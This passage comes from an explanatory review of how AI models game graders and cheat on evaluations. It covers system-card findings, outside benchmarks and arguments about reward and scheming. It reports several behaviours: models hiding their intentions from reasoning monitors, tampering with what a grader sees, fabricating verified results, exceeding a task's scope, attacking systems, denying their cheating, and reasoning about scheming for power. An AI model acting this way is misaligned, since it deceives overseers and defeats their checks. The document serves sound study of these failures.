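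This was an exploitative shift if the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, describes the intended goal. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the two versions, so the size of the shift is unknown. Still, the episode shows that a model can pass a large developer's offline tests and user trials and then be rejected by the developer's own staff a few days later.

### Reading the reasoning of a model in training

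Exploits in coding tasks are harder to notice than the flattery that ChatGPT users saw, because the tests pass and the final code may look ordinary. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers looked for such exploits in a reasoning model they were training with RLVR. The model had learned to pass coding tasks without solving them, for example by making the program exit before all the tests had run.

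The researchers used GPT-4o, a weaker model, as a monitor. Given only the model's actions and outputs, it caught about 60 percent of the attempts known to contain these exploits. Adding the chain of thought raised this to about 95 percent, because the model often wrote down its plans. These figures cover exploits that the researchers had already identified, so they do not measure how many unfamiliar ones the monitor would have missed.

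Penalising the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged can backfire. The model in the study learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning while it continued to cheat. The penalty made the monitor part of the reward, and the model then exploited the monitor as well.

OpenAI still finds written reasoning useful for monitoring newer models. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a developer's report on model testing, says that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. But the reasoning alone was sometimes not enough. In tests with impossible coding tasks or broken tools, the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often reasoned about workarounds or planned to be open about the failure. Only its final reply, which a monitor limited to the reasoning could not see, presented unverified work as finished.

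GPT-5.6 Sol also had slightly more control over its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the models to follow rules about how they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. With about 5,000 tokens of reasoning, Sol succeeded 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. These low rates suggest neither model could easily hide a plan from a monitor, but OpenAI is investigating the increase.

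### Claude Opus 4.8 and its unseen graders

Developers who read training transcripts have also found models reasoning about the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls this the most concerning trend in the model's training. Some of the clearest cases came from early in training, on tasks where the model operated ordinary software through its graphical interface. The instructions didn't mention a grader, but there were hints that no real user was involved, such as a computer with only one usable application.

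In one case, the task was to schedule a social media post with no hashtags in the text. In its reasoning, the model discussed whether a grader would look for a signature in the stored post, reread the instruction and listed the grader's probable checks. In another, the task was to schedule a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model's reasoning covered the possibility that the grader's clock might be set earlier and ways to satisfy the grader, although the model could have asked the user about the date.

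Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model, at that stage, saw itself as prioritizing the appearance of success over actual success. The lesson fits that interpretation better than the social media post does. In the post, the imagined grader's checks closely matched the user's instructions, so thinking about the grader probably did no harm.

Anthropic also measured how common this reasoning was by having another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. In roughly 0.1 percent of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. It sometimes submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong, or worked out the scoring formula from a stated baseline score and optimised its answer for that formula.

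The researchers used a second method to look for reasoning that the model did not write down. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each with a natural language autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activations into short plain-language descriptions. A Claude-based classifier then flagged descriptions that were about a grader. In about 5 percent of episodes, it found grader awareness that did not appear in the prompt or the model's output.

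That figure could be too low or too high. If a model thought about its grader during 1 percent of its tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss this in about 60 percent of episodes. But if the decoder and classifier together wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, about 5 percent of episodes would contain a false alarm. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the awareness is real, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

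Most of this awareness did not look like cheating. In 0.5 percent of all sampled episodes, a second classifier judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. This figure can't be compared directly with the 5 percent because it includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, where thinking about the grader is less surprising.

While monitoring internal use, outside training, Anthropic found one case in which Opus 4.8 went beyond speculation and planned to hide test failures from a grader. The grader, a second language model, read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and told Opus 4.8 to continue if tests seemed to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind these messages and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean test output to push the earlier failures out of those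 400 kilobytes. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering, because it alters only what the grader sees. Anthropic describes attempts to bypass such graders as very rare.

Anthropic concluded that the trend had not led to worse behaviour overall. It saw no clear instances of similar overt reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared a draft of the assessment with Anthropic's internal discussions and pointed out that none of the tests was designed to detect training-gaming, which means behaving in whatever way training seems to reward. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would have been desirable. A model good at satisfying graders might therefore also pass the tests that Anthropic based its conclusion on.

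### What grader awareness changed in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic investigated the effects more closely in its next model, which it released in two forms with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to their *System Card* (2026), grader awareness was concentrated in coding environments where Anthropic thought a model-based grader was easiest to exploit, and awareness that looked exploitative occurred almost nowhere else. Both kinds became more common in these environments as training went on. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes.

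Anthropic then tested whether grader awareness affected the model's behaviour. It compared the model's activations on a prompt about writing code with those on prompts that also mentioned training and grading, and used the difference to suppress the awareness while the model worked. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. The part of its reward that depended on its behaviour also fell. The code and the general approach seemed mostly unchanged, although Anthropic did not measure this.

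This is stronger evidence than a transcript, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and observed the result. It suggests that training taught the model to present its work in ways graders liked, partly by making it think about graders. These habits seem close to a benign shift. Anthropic calls them superficial but not obviously desirable.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real internal use, so a habit that depends on it may be weaker outside training. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage them. Anthropic did not directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit loopholes in general, which it says would involve strengthening the awareness and looking for more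 exploitative behaviour. It ran these analyses on a different version of the model and warns that the released one could give significantly different results.

In one coding session, the project's version history contained the reference solution, and the instructions did not forbid the model from reading it. The model recognised that it was doing a graded task, matched the reference and justified its choice as ordinary good engineering. Its final report did not mention the reference. According to the decoded activations, the reasoning had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. Anthropic found the session partly by luck, because a probe meant to detect boredom had flagged it.

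Anthropic ran probes like this one on every transcript during most of the model's post-training. It sometimes fixed training problems that the probes revealed, but it never used their scores as a reward. Doing so could have taught the model to evade the probes, much as penalising written reasoning had taught OpenAI's model to hide its intentions.

### GPT-5.6 in tests and in ordinary use

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the situation in the prompt. To measure it, the company had GPT-5.4 Thinking read the chains of thought of newer models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed in some training and evaluation tasks, and did so more than GPT-5.5 in a set of evaluations. Rates were particularly high on impossible coding tasks.

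OpenAI simulated ordinary use by having the new model continue conversations that users had started with an earlier model, and the rate was very low. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5 had little grader awareness in real use. The two companies used different methods, so their agreement makes it more likely that models treat tests and training differently from everyday work. However, OpenAI monitored only written reasoning, and Anthropic's results suggest that most grader awareness never appears there.

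A model can have a low rate of metagaming and still behave badly in ordinary use. In simulations of the company's internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase. The model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results. In one case, it changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. The script had been given the expected value instead of computing it.

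In simulated ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. A single dishonesty rate for each model would have hidden one of these changes. OpenAI suspects that misaligned behaviour in coding work increased partly because the new model is more persistent, especially at the highest reasoning effort levels. The absolute rates of this behaviour remained low.

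### Inferring motives from written reasoning

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. A model that believes one answer is right but that its grader expects another could give the expected answer because it wants a high score, or because it reasons that a low score would lead training to change its goals. Both motives produce the same answer, and a model could use the second line of reasoning to protect bad goals as well as good ones.

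More reasoning does not necessarily make a model's motive clearer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes earlier tests in which a model seemed to reason about the grader or the reward in almost every environment. It often correctly recognised that it was in an alignment evaluation, reasoned at length and chose the misaligned action anyway. Højmark and colleagues argue that written reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on beliefs about the grader that it does not write down, and its reasoning often does not match its final action. They therefore changed beliefs about the grader directly, and found that the behaviour of a model from late in training changed as a result.

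### Why the published rates are hard to compare

The system cards measure different things, even when they describe the same model.

| Model | Where researchers looked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summaries of training transcripts | Speculation about satisfying a grader against the purpose of the task | About 0.1% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal activations in training | Grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned | About 5% of episodes |
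| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal activations in training | Awareness that looked exploitative, whether or not the prompt mentioned grading | 0.5% of episodes |
| A version of Claude Mythos 5 | Internal activations in coding environments | Unwritten grader awareness | Rose during training, mostly where graders were easy to exploit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning in evaluations | Reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring | Higher than GPT-5.5 |

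The highest and lowest figures for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor of 50. If one company published only the first kind of figure and another only the second, their models could look very different even if they behaved identically. A company that did not look for grader awareness would have no figure for it to report.

Developers also decide which findings to publish. Claude Mythos Preview also reviewed the Mythos 5 assessment and noted that some parts gave less detail because Anthropic considered the information competitively sensitive. It found no cases where this made Mythos 5 look safer than it was. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, which came from another Anthropic model.

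Anthropic's tools first select the episodes that look most concerning, and researchers then choose examples from among them, so the published transcripts are not a random sample. Selecting episodes this way is sensible for finding problems, and one authentic transcript proves that a behaviour can occur in a real training run. But readers can't tell from a few striking transcripts how many similar episodes the company found.

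Much of the screening also depends on models from the same family as the one under study. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts of Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested for favouritism, Opus 4.7 gave slightly higher scores to transcripts it believed came from Claude. The difference was at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to hide an obvious problem. But the test would not detect a blind spot that both models share, because neither would recognise the behaviour as a problem in any model's transcript.

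These reports also cannot establish why one model reasons about graders more than its predecessor. Successive models differ in size, data, training environments and much else, and developers publish few of the details. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since Anthropic saw grader awareness rise during a single training run. To isolate that cause, a developer would have to repeat a run, changing only the graders, and none of these system cards reports such a comparison.

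## Cheating rates measured in finished models

Outside testers can test models from several companies on the same tasks and count cheating in the same way, so their rates are easier to compare than those in the companies' own system cards. They can measure how often a finished model cheats on a particular set of tasks, but because they rarely know how the developer trained it, they usually can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

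### One set of runs, three measures of ability

Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and even detected cheating can make its ability very hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

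$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task with $t = h$ has a success rate of one half.

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that a task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with those runs:

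| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves five honestly, cheats on six and fails nine. Its success rate is 25 percent if cheating counts as failure, 55 percent if cheating counts as success, and 36 percent if the tester drops the six cheating runs. Thirty hours is therefore within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

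Each rule also has its own bias. Counting cheating runs as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Dropping them is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it could not. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found that most models cheat more as tasks get harder, so dropping cheating runs probably overstates a model's ability.

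METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is well outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure has a narrower interval, but it still depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since any cheat it missed counts as a success. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge the model's ability, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

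OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Five models on British cybersecurity tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study in which models had to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, but each has rules and a defined scope. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition includes failed attempts and does not require an intent to deceive.

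AISI had a language model read the reasoning and actions in each run and label any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats that people had already identified. Because the monitor may still miss some cheating, AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, which also assumes that few false alarms remain.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI tested five models. They tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, reportedly with 475 runs per model. With that many independent runs, the margin of error for a model that cheats 12.6 percent of the time is

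$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.126 \times 0.874}{475}} \approx 0.030$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two such models is larger, about 4 points. The highest and lowest rates in the study are 6.3 points apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap, but it could easily explain most differences between neighbouring models. The real uncertainty about how the models would behave on other tasks is probably greater, because repeated attempts at one task tend to resemble each other.

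AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, though five models are too few to rule out a modest trend. It suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. The models also differed in how they cheated. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that were not the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

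AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) investigated the incident and warned that, because there was so much data, it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

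AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI notes that this may sometimes have been a misunderstanding rather than a lie.

A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models disavowed cheating strategies when asked and seemed to know that users did not want them. The two findings are compatible because a model can agree that a strategy is wrong in general without recognising or admitting that it has just used it. The findings also come from different generations of models.

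The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they cheated, because they often did so without discussing it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each action, rarely wrote any before the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI could not fully see the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this analysis.

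Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found the chain of thought more useful for monitoring, but their monitor also had access to the model's actions, and they measured its success rate only on known exploits in one model's coding tasks. AISI measured how often the reasoning mentioned the cheating at all.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes newer models and finds much larger differences between them. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they do not end up in training data.

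The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

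| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than the models at the top of the table, by a margin that sampling error can't plausibly explain. The order among the best models is less certain. Even with at least 125 runs per model, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Google's do here, so the developer is a poor guide to a model's behaviour.

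An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how the cheating is distributed among them. A model would score about 4 percent if it cheated once in every 25 runs on every kind of task, or if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a business whose work resembles that one scenario would see constant cheating despite the low published rate. Faisal's statement that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system "in 62.8% of scenarios" is slightly wrong, because the figure is the average share of runs in which it did so. The model may have cheated at least once in many more scenarios than that.

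Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still behave badly elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as GPT-6.2 Astra. Language models simulated a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have corrected this behaviour by version 6.2, or it may appear only in tasks that already involve hacking. A model may also cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested.

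### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

The hardest part of measuring cheating is deciding whether it has happened. AISI relied on a language model's judgement, but researchers can also design the task to make it clear whether a model cheated.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) uses programming tests that no honest solution can pass. If the task is to count the days between two dates, for example, a test might require an answer of five for 1 March and 3 March. Thaman (2026) explains in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that a solution can pass such tests only by exploiting them. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and nobody has to interpret individual answers.

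The drawback of impossible tasks is that an honest model always fails them. Some models may cheat only when they have no other way to succeed, so their cheating rate on these tasks will be higher than in ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution. Unless the instructions say that the written description takes priority, a model could also reasonably but mistakenly think that the tests are a better record of what the user wants.

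Thaman says ImpossibleBench measures the capability to fabricate a solution rather than the propensity to take shortcuts. The benchmark seems to measure both, since a model able to exploit the tests can still report that the task is impossible.

### Exploits planted by the researchers

Roth and colleagues use tasks that a model can complete honestly, but they plant ways to cheat and record whether the model uses them. They took text-based games such as Wordle, Battleship and the Tower of Hanoi from a collection called TextArena, and gave the model access to a simulated file system. Hack-Verifiable TextArena contains four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, the model can read a hidden file with the solution or take advantage of a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

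A program checks every action against the list of planted exploits, so the same action always gets the same label. The researchers gave each model five attempts at each game. An attempt consisted of three games in a row, with the model remembering the earlier ones, and it counted as a hack if the model used an exploit in any of the three. These are the results for five of the 12 models:

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading opponent's instructions | Altering opponent's input | Average |
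|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The models' ranking depends on the exploit. Of the 12 models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often but altered its opponent's input far more often than any other. A benchmark that offered only bugs would have made it look like the most honest model. The researchers also chose to weight each exploit equally in the averages, so the weights don't reflect how often such opportunities occur in real work.

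Automatic detection makes the labels consistent, but not necessarily correct. The program counts reading the hidden solution as a hack even if the model opened the file while exploring and then solved the puzzle itself. The ordinary prompt gave only the rules of the game, and a player with access to some files might think that looking through them is part of the game. Altering an opponent's input is harder to excuse. The program also misses any exploit that the researchers did not plant.

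*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) later applied the method to Terminal Bench, a set of practical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. This partly answers the objection that few people need an AI agent to play Wordle.

### Hidden tests, judges and command logs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let models cheat in ordinary ways and compared several methods of catching them. As in the date task, the agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agent about them.

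Researchers looked for cheating using held-out tests, a language model that judged the agent's work, and a check for edited test files. They compared these methods with each other and with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests added very little.

Held-out tests are an imperfect sign of cheating. A lookup list will fail them, but so will an honest program with a bug that the visible tests miss, like those Zhang found. Held-out tests can also miss tampering, because an agent might write a correct program and edit the test file anyway. They are good for checking whether a program works, while a judge that reads the whole record can often see how the agent got it to pass, though ambiguous cases remain difficult.

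Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* extends this kind of test to longer jobs, such as analysing logs or building a small machine-learning model in several steps. The instructions do not mention cheating or oversight. In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for entries that met certain conditions. OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a file meant for the grader and copied them. Its answer was correct, so the benchmark counted the run as both a success and a cheat, whereas a test of correctness alone would have counted only the success.

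Thaman flagged cheating by applying fixed rules to a log of each agent's commands and file changes. In a manual check of 50 flagged runs, three were false alarms, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a folder's contents without using them. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cheats, but if only a small share of unflagged runs contained cheats, a sample of 50 could easily include none.

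Across 13 models, the cheating rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These percentages seem to come from 180 tasks per model, 40 done singly and 140 as parts of longer chains, in which case 13.9 percent is 25 cheats. A model that cheated independently on one task in a hundred would still complete 180 tasks without cheating about one time in six, so a measured rate of zero doesn't mean that the model never cheats.

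R1-Zero can be compared unusually directly with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining. V3, whose post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6 percent of the time. R1-Zero cheated more in all four families of tasks, so the comparison is some of the better evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating in a full-sized model. But the two models differ in their entire post-training, not just in the use of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also lacked the later training that developers normally give a model before release, so its rate is a poor estimate for commercial models trained with reinforcement learning.

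Thaman also found that 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the chain of thought. One agent, for instance, justified inventing a result as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. AISI, however, found that models often cheat without writing about it. The findings may differ because Thaman tested different and mostly older models.

### How difficulty, instructions and other agents change the rate

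Roth and colleagues made three of their games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models, the hack rate rose with each step. In Thaman's benchmark, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. As models improve, a fixed set of tasks becomes easier for them, so their cheating rate on it could fall even if they remain just as likely to cheat when they get stuck.

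When Roth and colleagues told five models to follow the rules, all of them hacked less, and an explicit ban on hacking reduced the rate further. None of these prompts brought it to zero overall. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under that threat. Each model had only about 30 attempts with each type of prompt, so small differences could be due to chance.

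*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger comparison run for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time with no instruction about cheating, and 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With that prompt, they searched the web less for solutions but were more likely to probe the evaluation software. A prompt can therefore redirect cheating towards methods that a tester may be less prepared to detect.

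Four models cheated more when told not to cheat. Some of these reversals may be chance. The study's 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model at each task under each prompt. That gives each model 23 attempts per prompt, so one additional cheat raises its rate by more than 4 points. However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their reasoning.

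Whether a model cheats also depends on its own recent behaviour. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A test that clears the model's memory after each task would miss this. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model now knows where to find the answer.

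Seeing a teammate cheat can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When agents that had seen this moved to a new problem with no submissions to see, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no submissions earlier either. Most published rates come from agents working alone, so they could greatly understate cheating in teams.

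### Why the published rates disagree

The largest studies differ in their tasks and even in what they count as one case:

| Study | Tasks | One case | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking within set rules | A run with an attempted cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary agent work | A run, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| Roth and colleagues | Games with planted exploits | Three games in a row | 8.5% to 28.5% |
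| Thaman | Data and programming work | Apparently a single task | 0% to 13.9% |

What counts as one case can change a cheating rate several times over. If a model hacked in 5 percent of games, independently from game to game, 14 percent of three-game attempts and 40 percent of ten-game attempts would contain at least one hack. Longer agent sessions also give a model more chances to cheat, so rates per session are comparable only if the sessions are similar.

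The same problem appears in a single experiment by Kouremetis. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4 percent of all runs and 37.1 percent of passes. Kouremetis compares the 37.1 percent with an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. It would be fairer to compare NIST's figure with a share of all runs, such as the 15.4 percent. That is still about 50 times as high, so the choice of denominator cannot explain the whole gap. The rest could come from different models, more access to the internet or a closer reading of the logs.

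Rates also depend on how many opportunities to cheat a test offers. Thaman removed some, such as access to the folder with the grader's files, and cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points (87.7 percent). That implies a drop from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models were the same, and their success at the tasks did not fall. Someone who saw only the two rates might have concluded that the second came from much more honest models.

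## Tests of whether a model follows its grader or its developers

Developers cannot tell from a low cheating rate why a model behaved well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks reward and a model that shares its developers' aims both earn full reward, so training does not favour either. They would behave differently only where the grader is wrong, absent or unable to affect the model, which is where developers most need the model to behave well.

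### Whether reward becomes a model's aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a model that wants reward, because reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the press strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. This can happen without the robot thinking about the button. The button press coincides with every success, but so does the sight of a blue wall if the bin is in a blue room, and we wouldn't expect the robot to start valuing blue walls.

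Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin, just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. He is answering the common reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it did not produce animals that pursue it above all else. A robot that already cared about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing instead of tidying.

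The argument is weaker for language models, and the essay says that Turner had not yet analysed how pretraining changes the starting point. A pretrained model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders, so it may already have thoughts about them that further training could strengthen. The essay also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might favour such thoughts, because working out what a grader will reward helps with every task, while knowing how to spot rubbish helps with only one. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader objection from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms.

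After models began exploiting tests in large numbers, Turner returned to the question in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, saying that the original essay was not about specification gaming. A model can write a lookup list because such lists have worked before, without seeking reward for its own sake. Turner now thinks reward could become a model's aim more easily than it seemed in 2022, partly because language models know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, but still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a model with that aim.

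Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that training could produce models that deliberately aim for reward. Some might value reward itself, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that these would try to seize control of the reward process. Others, which Carlsmith calls schemers, would seek reward to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. A schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current episode, and expect that scoring well now will help it get what it wants later.

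Many different goals could meet these conditions. A model whose goal was to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century would have a reason to score well in training, and so would one whose goal was to fill the world with statues. Training could therefore happen to produce any of these goals and then strengthen it, even though no developer intended it.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward in the current episode. Training also keeps changing a model that has begun to play along with it, so the goal may not survive, and a model that foresaw this would have less reason to play along. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for goal-directed models capable of it and trained with the methods of the time, and described the figure as a gut estimate.

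Turner and Carlsmith agree that a high reward does not reveal what a model is aiming for. To find out, researchers have to test how the model behaves when its grader rewards something other than what its developers want.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a test that changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how much the model's behaviour changes (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They teach the model the new belief before it sees any task by training it on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They do not put the belief in the prompt because a model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise it as a test. In one transcript that they selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and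 users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

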